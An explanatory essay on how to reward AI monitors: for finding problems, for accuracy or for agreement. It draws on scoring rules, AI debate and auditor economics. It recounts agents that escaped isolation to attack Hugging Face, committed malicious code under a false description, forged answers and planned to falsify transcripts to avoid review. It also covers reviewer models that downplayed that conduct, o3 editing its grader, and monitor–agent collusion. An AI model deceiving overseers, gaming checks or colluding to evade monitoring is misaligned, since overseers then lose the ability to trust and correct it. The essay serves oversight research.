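# Should AI monitors be rewarded for finding problems or for agreement?

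## What AI monitors do and what they can be rewarded for

An AI monitor is an AI model that reviews another AI system's output or conduct and can flag problems. The monitored system is often an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, running commands and writing code. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers give much of the reading to monitors and must decide what to reward them for.

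The principal is the person or organisation that sets the rewards and wants to know what is true. It could reward a monitor for each problem it finds, for the right verdict, whether "problem" or "no problem", or for agreement with a reference judgement such as a person's. Or it could decline to rely on incentives between AI systems at all, because a monitor and the system it watches may collude whatever the rewards are.

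### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent now typically watches another, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. The aim is to stop an agent before it does harm.

Monitors mostly read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working on a task. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines actions as the agent's outputs and its tool calls (the instructions it sends to other software). Some monitors see both actions and reasoning, while others see only one. This makes a large difference, because a command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying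 evidence, and the reasoning may show which it was doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see actions alone. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, call the chain of thought the most informative signal currently available. They treat action-only monitoring as a minimum, adequate for tasks where a harmful action is incriminating by itself. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists two further sources of evidence: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and the messages that agents send one another.

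None of this evidence is guaranteed to last. In AISI's tests, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Monitors look for mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). A flag can trigger an automated safeguard or send the case to a person. Large developers combine several such steps. OpenAI's internal system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

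METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

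### The reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 gave an unusually public view of AI models reviewing other AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software cache. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

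Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research under contract to METR. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of it to review agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) frankly discusses how far to trust those pages.

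The reviewers "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a false, harmless-sounding description. The reviewer's write-up did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewer about the episode, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as the agent knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too.

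In the other warning, METR wrote that its method was not robust to deceptive reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral reviewer, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators also worried that reading the transcripts might give the reviewers the idea of colluding. They did not notice any reviewer lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

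These were general-purpose agents working from prompts, and better prompts helped somewhat. The episode shows that a capable model, asked to review a transcript containing a theft and a lie, can read it and produce a summary in which neither stands out. It isn't evidence for any particular reward, because METR did not compare different ways of rewarding a reviewer. A developer who wants to train away the tendency to write such summaries has to choose what to reward.

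### How a reward shapes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding a model for a behaviour means only that the behaviour raises this number. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* says they learn through this training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

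Training favours whatever raises the score, even where that differs from what the developer intended. The ExploitGym agents give some idea of what pursuing a score can look like. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break using the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks tried to fool the automated scorer, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. They then held back because they believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI ran no such check. To get past the check they expected, they researched ways to falsify the transcripts. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, so the case shows agents chasing a score but not where the tendency came from.

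Like any other model in training, a monitor will learn to flag if it is rewarded for flagging and to agree if it is rewarded for agreement. If agreement is rewarded, it may learn to agree without reading very carefully.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Suppose a monitor has two possible verdicts, "problem" and "no problem", and each case either contains a problem or does not. That leaves four outcomes, each with a reward attached:

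| | The case contains a problem | The case contains no problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor flags it** | catch: +g | false alarm: −f |
| **The monitor passes it** | miss: −m | correct pass: 0 |

A false alarm is a flag where there is no problem, and a miss is a real problem that goes unflagged. METR's reviewers made both kinds of error. A sweep for falsified tool calls found 96 transcripts but missed the falsification by the agent that had founded the message board. Another reviewer reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

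Four rates describe a monitor's record over many cases. For example, a monitor might review 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real problem, and flag 30 transcripts, 15 of them correctly.

- The **base rate**, the share of reviewed cases that contain a real problem, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- **Recall**, the share of real problems that the monitor flags, is 15 in 20, or 75%.
- **Precision**, the share of flags that point to real problems, is 15 in 30, or 50%.
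- The **false-alarm rate**, the share of faultless cases that the monitor flags, is 15 in 980, or about 1.5%.

The last two figures are based on the same 15 mistakes, which look negligible as a share of the faultless transcripts but serious as a share of the flags that somebody has to read.

Now let p be the probability, by the monitor's own estimate, that a given case contains a problem. If it flags the case, it gains g with probability p and loses f with probability 1 − p. If it passes the case, it loses m with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Flagging has the higher expected reward when

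p·g − (1 − p)·f > −p·m

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·(f + g + m) > f, and so the monitor should flag when

p > f / (f + g + m)

The right-hand side is the flagging threshold. If false alarms carry no penalty (f = 0), the threshold is zero, and the best policy is to flag every case that has any chance of containing a problem. With g = f = 1 and m = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so the monitor flags any case it rates as more likely than not to contain a problem. Adding a penalty of m = 2 for misses lowers the threshold to 0.25. If the monitor estimates a 30% chance of a problem, flagging has an expected loss of 0.4 under either of these last two settings. Passing has an expected loss of 0 when m = 0, so the monitor passes the case, but 0.6 when m = 2, so it flags the case.

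The reward for a catch and the penalty for a miss enter the formula only as a sum, so a reward of 2 for catching a problem affects the decision to flag in the same way as a penalty of 2 for missing one. Their effects would differ if the monitor had any influence over how many problems arise, because more problems would raise the score of a monitor rewarded for catches and lower the score of one penalized for misses.

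The threshold also determines only what a monitor does with its estimate p, which may be bad. A reviewer that has adopted the agent's point of view may assign a low probability to a problem an outsider would see at once, and lowering the threshold helps only if it falls below that estimate. A reward can also improve the estimates, provided that careful reading earns more than careless reading. When f = 0 it doesn't, because a monitor that flags everything collects g for every problem without reading anything.

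### Finding, accuracy and agreement rewards

The three ways of paying a monitor correspond to different entries in the table of outcomes. These are their simplest versions, with one variant:

| Reward | g | f | m | The monitor flags when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | there is any chance of a problem |
| Accuracy reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | the chance of a problem is above 0.5 |
| Accuracy reward, misses penalised | 1 | 1 | 2 | the chance of a problem is above 0.25 |
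| Agreement reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | the chance that the reference verdict is "problem" is above 0.5 |

A finding reward gives the monitor credit for flagging a problem. The crudest kind rewards every flag, right or wrong. A more careful kind rewards only flags that someone confirms, but unless unconfirmed flags are penalized, the monitor still has no incentive to hold one back.

An accuracy reward gives the monitor credit for a correct verdict in either direction. The obvious version gives 1 for a catch, 1 for a correct pass and 0 for either error. This looks different from the row in the table, but the incentive is the same, because flagging a faultless case still leaves the monitor 1 worse off than passing it, whether through a forgone reward or a fine. For the flagging decision, then, a finding reward with a fine of 1 for each false alarm is equivalent to an accuracy reward. Much of the choice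 between the two is therefore about the size of the fine, f.

An agreement reward keeps the same reward amounts, but the columns now stand for the reference verdict instead of whether the case contains a problem. The monitor therefore does best by predicting the reference verdict. If the reference is always right, this is equivalent to an accuracy reward. But suppose the reference is a human reviewer who misses nine in ten instances of some subtle kind of sabotage. A monitor that is certain it has found such an instance maximizes its expected reward by passing the case, because the chance that the reviewer will report a problem is only 0.1, well under the threshold.

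In practice, rewarding a monitor for accuracy often means rewarding it for agreement, because the principal seldom knows the correct answer. It does know when it has planted the problems itself or can run a conclusive test. Otherwise, it has to ask someone, and the monitor is then rewarded for agreeing with the judgment it gets, which is hopefully correct.

### Agreement with whom?

The word "agreement" covers three relations between a monitor and someone else's judgement, and they deserve very different degrees of trust.

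A monitor can agree with the monitored system, meaning that it accepts the system's own account of what it did and why. METR's reviewers drifted into doing this. No principal would reward it on purpose, but badly chosen rewards and penalties can produce something close to it. If a monitor loses 9 points for a false alarm, earns 1 for a catch and loses nothing for a miss, it will let through anything it is less than 90% sure is a problem.

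A monitor can also agree with other monitors, for instance by matching the majority of a panel. Agreement is useful to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes. The two reviewers of the malicious code change ran on the same model and both leaned towards leniency, so rewarding them for matching each other would have reinforced the error. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) leaves open whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company or will favour it.

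Finally, a monitor can agree with human labels, which is how monitors are usually measured. Hall and Thompson test AI auditors this way on a set of transcripts that METR had people label for misbehaviour. The auditors catch a good deal of it, but they raise more false alarms the harder they try to catch everything. In one transcript, o3, an older OpenAI model, was given a programming task and instead edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. All the AI auditors agreed with the human label, which nobody would dispute. Labels of that quality require a person to have read and understood the transcript. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff could not read many of the episodes closely enough to check for themselves what had happened.

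## The case for paying a monitor for the problems it finds

The argument for rewarding monitors for finding problems starts from how easy approval is. A monitor can write "no problem" without reading anything, and if only 2% of transcripts contain a problem, it will be right 98% of the time. Careful reading can improve that record by at most two verdicts in a hundred, and other pressures discourage it. Training may penalise long answers, deployed monitors run under time and budget limits, and a habit of searching is harder to learn than a stock phrase of approval.

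Let c be the cost of searching one case, in units of reward, and r the chance that a search turns up a problem that is there. As before, p is the chance of a problem, g the reward for a catch and m the penalty for a miss. If searching raises no false alarms, it beats passing everything when

p·r·(g + m) > c

With p = 2%, r = 75% and c = 0.1, g + m has to exceed about 6.7. One point per correct verdict is far too little, but ten points per catch is enough. The formula supports concentrating incentives on the few cases where searching changes the outcome. These incentives need not be rewards for finding problems, because here too a penalty for misses counts the same as a reward for catches. If monitoring makes problems rarer, p falls and the monitor gains less from searching, a difficulty that game theorists study in the inspection game.

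Flaws are also easier to prove than their absence. Suppose an agent writes a program that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the monitor reports that the program answers "yes" for 2100. Anyone who knows the rule for century years can check this in a minute, and the program is wrong however it handles other years. A monitor that tries fifty years and finds no errors has established much less. The year 2100 is a certificate, meaning evidence attached to a flag that somebody can check independently. A verdict of "no problem" usually comes with nothing comparable. A certificate lets a principal that did not know the right verdict in advance check whether a catch is real and reward the monitor accordingly.

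An agent that gains from approval also has reason to describe its work favourably and leave out the problems. The agent in the Hugging Face attack, for example, gave its malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. A monitor that gains from exposing problems has reason to report what the agent left out. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) cites a similar result from 1986 by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. They found that a decision maker who takes information at face value and draws no conclusions from silence is more likely to learn what matters when several informants have conflicting interests.

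### Enforcers who keep the fine

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler made an early version of this case in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), where their concern was bribery. Suppose an inspector on a fixed salary catches someone who faces a fine of 1,000. The inspector gains nothing by reporting the offence, and the offender would pay up to 1,000 to stop the report, so almost any bribe leaves both better off.

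Becker and Stigler's remedy was to let the enforcer keep the fine. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes the scheme. Private people and firms investigate and prosecute, a successful enforcer keeps the whole proceeds, and an unsuccessful one repays the defendant's legal expenses. An enforcer who can collect 1,000 from a conviction has no reason to accept a smaller bribe, and the offender has no reason to offer a larger one. Becker and Stigler also considered having the state pay wages high enough to make bribes not worth the risk and recover the expense by charging enforcers an entry fee.

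The size of the reward matters a great deal, and English legal history has examples of rewards set too low and too high. Garoupa and Klerman (2010), in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, describe the informers who prosecuted minor offences in early modern England, often for half of the fine. Because an informer could earn less than the offender stood to lose, informers and offenders made illegal private settlements. Complaints about Sir Stephen Proctor, who held a monopoly on one kind of prosecution, grew so serious that James I imprisoned him in the Tower of London. Competition helped somewhat, because an offender who paid off one informer could still be prosecuted by another who knew of the offence.

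A statute of 1744 made the opposite mistake. It paid ten shillings to anyone who brought a beggar before a magistrate. The beggar faced a few days in a house of correction, which most beggars seem to have minded less than losing a few shillings. Enforcers and beggars staged acts of vagrancy and split the money.

If an AI monitor's reward for catching a problem is smaller than what the monitored system loses when flagged, there is room for a bargain in which the monitor stays quiet. If the reward is larger than that loss, the two systems can gain by manufacturing problems together. Either bargain requires a way for one system to pass a benefit to the other. For example, two copies of one model that take turns in the two roles could exchange favours. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written about using many AI systems against one another, thinks developers can make such bargains hard to strike.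 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of that approach, disagrees.

Landes and Posner objected instead that the scheme produces too much enforcement. A state may set a fine far above the harm done so that it can deter offenders while catching few of them. But a high fine gives a private enforcer who keeps it a reason to catch more. An AI developer can avoid this by setting the monitor's reward below the monitored system's penalty, but then both can again gain from a bribe that is more than the reward and less than the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the enforcement model to AI auditors and lets the rewards change during training.

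### Two advocates or one investigator

Even without corruption, a single neutral investigator can be poor value. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why, and the restatement by Beniers and colleagues gives what is needed for a worked example.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to extend an agent's permissions, cut them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for extending them, for cutting them, both or neither. Searching for either kind costs 1 and turns up evidence with probability 0.4, independently of the other search. If the searches find only one kind, the developer acts on it. If they find both kinds or neither, the developer leaves the permissions alone.

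The model's key assumption is that the developer can tie rewards only to the decision. The decision is easy to verify, but the quality of the evidence behind it may be hard to specify in advance. If one investigator earns w whenever the permissions change and nothing when they stay the same, the question is whether a search on the second side is worth the effort.

- With probability 0.6 the search on the first side found nothing. The second search then has a 0.4 chance of earning w.
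- With probability 0.4 the search on the first side found something. The second search then has a 0.4 chance of finding evidence that cancels it, which costs the investigator w.

The expected gain from the second search is 0.6 × 0.4 × w − 0.4 × 0.4 × w, or 0.08w. That search costs 1, so the developer must offer a reward w of at least 12.5 to get both sides investigated. Since the permissions change in 48% of cases, the developer should expect to pay 0.48 × 12.5, or 6, for work that costs 2.

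With two advocates, one earns w only if the developer extends the permissions, and the other earns w only if the developer cuts them. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the other does not, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of about 4.17 is enough to cover an advocate's cost of searching, and the expected payment to the pair is 2, equal to the cost of their work.

In general, with search cost K and success probability x, the two conditions are

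one investigator: x(1 − 2x)·w ≥ K

each advocate: x(1 − x)·w ≥ K

Once x, the chance that searching one side turns up evidence, reaches one half, no reward will get a single investigator to search both sides, because the second search is at least as likely to cancel a reward as to earn one. Paying for the status quo doesn't help, since an investigator could collect that money without searching. Both problems arise because the investigator is paid the same for two strong findings that cancel out as for no findings.

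The argument is weaker for a monitor that can attach certificates. If the principal can check each piece of evidence, it can reward one monitor for every confirmed finding, whichever side the finding supports, and doesn't need two partisans. The model also assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, which is optimistic for language models. It fits best where the principal can score an outcome but not the reasoning that led to it.

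Beniers and colleagues considered what happens when both advocates have two periods to search and one finds evidence in the first. The other can then only restore the status quo, so she gives up unless she is rewarded for that too. But paying advocates for the status quo rewards some idleness. If they search in turn, the principal can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. In the example, if the first has found evidence, a reward of 2.5 for restoring the status quo is enough, because 0.4 × 2.5 covers the cost of 1. Searching in turn makes the decision slower. A monitor that reads finished work is already in the second advocate's position, with a definite claim to overturn.

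### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using opposed rewards to train AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. The basic game has two models and a human judge:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to choose the one that made the most useful true statement.

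The game is zero-sum, meaning one model's gain is the other's loss, so each model maximises its own chance of winning. The hope is that honesty is then the best strategy. That rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice loses if she has no answer to that. She can't switch to Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

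The debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, the one on which the two models most disagree, so the judge never hears a full comparison of beaches, temperatures and flights. Either model can win by refuting one step in the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't tell which moves are good but can count the score at the end.

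Neither model has to lie in a debate, since both may defend the same answer. Lawyers with assigned clients don't have that option, and neither does a monitor rewarded only for finding fault. Debate is also mainly a training method, so once training is over, a developer can use a model's opening answer and skip the debate.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea. The principal has no independent definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so two models that share a reward could earn it by agreeing on a consistent set of falsehoods. Their method depends on each model having a reason to expose the other.

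### What the complexity results prove

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Complexity theorists usually treat problems that such algorithms can solve as feasible. Irving and colleagues then asked what this judge could decide with different kinds of help.

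| Help available to the judge | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | P: the judge can work out the answer |
| One model that supplies evidence | NP: the judge can check the answer once it has the evidence |
| A claim and one rebuttal | Σ₂P: a claim exists that survives every possible reply |
| A debate of polynomial length | PSPACE: all problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long they take |

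The last row is their theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate produces the right answer. For example, suppose Alice gives a false total for the number of primes below one billion, which is 50,847,534. She must then say how many of these primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they are disputing a single number. To catch the false total, the judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime, which is easy.

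The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The judge in the theorem is also a suitably chosen algorithm, so the result does not show that people are good enough judges.

The halving trick relies heavily on unlimited computing power. Without it, the trick can help the liar. Suppose N is the product of two different prime numbers, each several hundred digits long, and Alice claims that N is itself prime. Bob can use a fast test to learn that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible divisors up to the square root of N into two ranges and asserts that neither contains a divisor. Bob knows that one of these assertions is false, but he would have to factor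 N to identify the false one in every round, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he has an even chance of being wrong at each split. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

In this case, Bob could run the fast test in front of the judge. The difficulty is serious when there is no such shortcut and an honest debater is confident that a long argument is wrong but can't feasibly find the bad step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who were then studying debate at OpenAI, described this in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. It directly undercuts the central claim, because a lie of this kind takes little effort to tell and a great deal of effort to refute.

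Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that limit how much the honest debater has to compute. The honest debater has a strategy that runs in polynomial time and still earns the higher expected payoff, whatever the opponent does and however much computing power the opponent has. The protocols also cover processes with random steps, which the 2018 construction could not handle. They require a known procedure of manageable length that would settle the question, with human judgement for the steps that need it. They therefore don't cover the hard case, in which an honest debater has good grounds for an answer but no such procedure.

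The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. The estimator no longer has to locate a flaw to express doubt. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't reliably pick out a mistaken probability, so it no longer benefits from a flaw that neither model can find. The proof that honesty wins with comparable computing power assumes that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Many practical arguments may satisfy this assumption, but a long chain in which every step has to hold could easily violate it.

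### What the defenders concede

Rewarding a monitor for findings works only as well as the principal can check them. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a very capable model to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they argue that its opponent can expose whatever is misleading. This requires some facts that neither side can fake. In their example, two debaters can argue indefinitely over whether a covered coin shows heads or tails, and the judge learns nothing. A monitor would need to point to evidence that the principal can check, such as a failing test that can be rerun or a command in a log that the agent could not edit.

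The monitor also has to be fined for false flags, which is why Becker and Stigler's unsuccessful enforcer pays the defendant's legal expenses. Suppose a monitor earns 10 for each confirmed catch, with the same 2% of cases containing a problem, a 75% chance of finding it and a search cost of 0.1 per case. Searching then earns an average of 0.05 per case, while flagging every case unread earns 0.2 if false alarms carry no fine. A small fine, just over 0.15 per false alarm, is enough to make searching earn more, provided that somebody confirms or rejects the flags.

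Finally, the judge has to be able to follow the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729, Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the disagreement to one small inference full of unfamiliar words. A person may be able to check that the inference is valid without knowing what the words mean, but Irving and colleagues reasonably expect readers to feel uneasy about this. Judges may also cling to what they already believe. A debate that follows one line of argument is bad at handling conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. And if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

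Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to notice some of these failures. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the debate has not settled the question. This check doesn't help if the judge has settled firmly on a lie. The researchers regard an honest admission that a question is too hard as acceptable, and a successful lie as potentially disastrous.

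## The case for paying a monitor for being right

A monitor that earns points only for confirmed problems earns less when the systems it watches behave better. An accuracy reward avoids this, because correctly passing a clean transcript earns as much as catching a problem, and missing a problem earns less. Suppose a monitor with 75% recall and no false alarms reviews 1,000 transcripts, and the share that contain a real problem falls from 2% to 0.2%. Its expected score drops from 15 to 1.5 if it earns one point per catch, but rises slightly, from 995 to 999.5, if it earns one point per correct verdict.

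A monitor that passes everything unread still earns almost as much as one that checks carefully, so paying for accuracy is only worthwhile if the principal measures it more finely than right or wrong.

### Scoring a probability

A monitor that puts the chance of sabotage at 30% and one that puts it at 1% may both answer "no problem", so the principal learns more by asking for the probability and scoring it. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports what it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is a problem and 0 if there isn't. Lower scores are better.

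Take a monitor that believes there is a 30% chance of a problem:

| It reports | Penalty if there is a problem (30%) | Penalty if there is none (70%) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Honesty is best here, and a line of algebra shows that it always is. If the monitor believes p and reports q, the expected penalty is

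p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The monitor's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. Exaggerating a 30% suspicion to 60% adds 0.09 to the penalty, and so does reporting it as zero.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of the squared difference, the same monitor's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero. Training on that score would teach the monitor to report zero whenever its estimate was below one half.

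With honest probabilities in hand, the principal can set the flagging threshold itself, and move it when the stakes change without retraining the monitor.

A proper score rewards a monitor for reporting its beliefs honestly, even if it has read nothing. Reading improves the monitor's expected score through the first term, p(1 − p), which shrinks as the monitor becomes surer either way. With a base rate of 2%, reporting 2% on every case gives an average penalty of about 0.020 per case. A search that finds three problems in four and raises no false alarms reduces this to about 0.005. The gain is less than 0.015, far below the search cost of 0.1 in the earlier example, so the principal would have to multiply the score by almost seven to make searching worthwhile. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant leaves it proper.

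Changing the mix of cases also works. If half of the cases contain a problem, the same search reduces the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.10, which is enough to justify the search without any multiplication. This is one reason to train AI auditors on a mix of faulty and faultless targets. The monitor's probabilities then need correcting before use, because half of its training cases contained a problem. A reported probability of 90% under that mix corresponds to only about 16% where 2% of cases contain a problem.

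The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, which is a weakness when the concern is rare disasters. A monitor that estimates a 1% chance of sabotage but reports 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to its expected penalty. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to what actually happened. The same understatement adds about 0.014, more than 150 times as much, and a monitor that reports zero receives an infinite penalty if sabotage occurs. A developer worried about rare, severe problems has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, with some cap on the penalty.

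### Auditors who run out of things to catch

The incentive problem with rewarding catches looks worse once the party being inspected can react. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023; revised version, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this for organisations that audit AI companies. The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that pays the auditors but can't tell good ones from bad.

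Each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or superficial. A thorough auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time in the main runs, but the extra expense leaves it 1 unit worse off than a superficial auditor, which detects nothing. The companies, which are racing each other to a valuable product, see this choice before they make their own. In a typical run, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is thorough.

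The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, a scheme the 2023 version calls "Bounty Incentives" and the 2024 version "Adversarial Incentives". Or it can pay every auditor and take the money back from those that let an unsafe company through, which both versions call "Vigilant Incentives". With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditors' payoffs come out as follows:

| Companies are | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, superficial auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, superficial auditor |
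|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is decisive because thorough auditors make the companies behave, which leaves nothing to catch and no bounty to collect. Raising the bounty doesn't help, since a thorough auditor never collects it. Under the vigilant scheme, a thorough auditor keeps its payment because the companies are safe, while a superficial one forfeits it because they aren't. Any payment above 1, the extra cost of being thorough, is enough to make thoroughness worthwhile.

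That reasoning assumes that auditors can think ahead. Bova and his co-authors also simulated auditors and companies that mostly copy their successful peers, the usual approach in evolutionary game theory. Under bounties, auditors became superficial and companies stayed unsafe wherever safety was worth having but didn't pay for itself. Vigilant payments made many auditors thorough, but not all. The top row of the table shows that if companies drift into being safe regardless, a superficial auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2. An accuracy reward therefore also favors superficial auditing when nothing goes wrong. Thorough auditors then become rarer, and unsafe conduct returns.

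Bova and his co-authors recommend the vigilant scheme and warn against combining it with bounties. In their simulations, converting 10% of the payment into a bounty weakened the benefit only slightly, but converting 20% eliminated it. This may be because the remaining payment was too small, not because bounties themselves do harm. If the total stays at 1.2, removing a fifth leaves 0.96, which no longer covers the extra cost of 1. A government with a larger budget could presumably fund both.

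They make an exception for bug bounties, the prizes that software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The company chooses to offer the prize and nobody punishes it for the flaw, so it has no reason to hide. They expect the problem to return if a regulator starts penalising companies for flaws that bounty hunters find. They also worry, though their model doesn't cover this, that auditors paid for each violation they find may exaggerate or invent violations when companies are behaving well.

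In the model, the government takes the payment back whenever an auditor misses something, but the model doesn't include how the government learns of the miss. Suppose instead that the government discovers only a share d of the misses. A superficial auditor whose clients are unsafe then keeps its payment the rest of the time, so by the same arithmetic the payment has to exceed 1/d. If the government discovers one miss in ten, it must pay more than 10 units to get 1 unit's worth of thoroughness. The paper does acknowledge that its scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently.

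All of this concerns organisations. A trained AI monitor doesn't leave the market when its income falls, and it stops collecting rewards once training ends, so a developer can train it on many problems and then deploy it where problems are rare. The result applies more directly if a developer trains the monitor and the monitored system together and the monitored system learns how good the monitor is. The ExploitGym agents used something like the model's conditional strategy when they held back forged answers because they expected a review.

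### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on rewarding inspectors for accuracy comes from the state of Gujarat in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most of them were textile factories, where a proper audit would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

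Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants with the state regulator. About half, picked at random, came under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant no longer did.
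3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days or so after the audit.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked some of those plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

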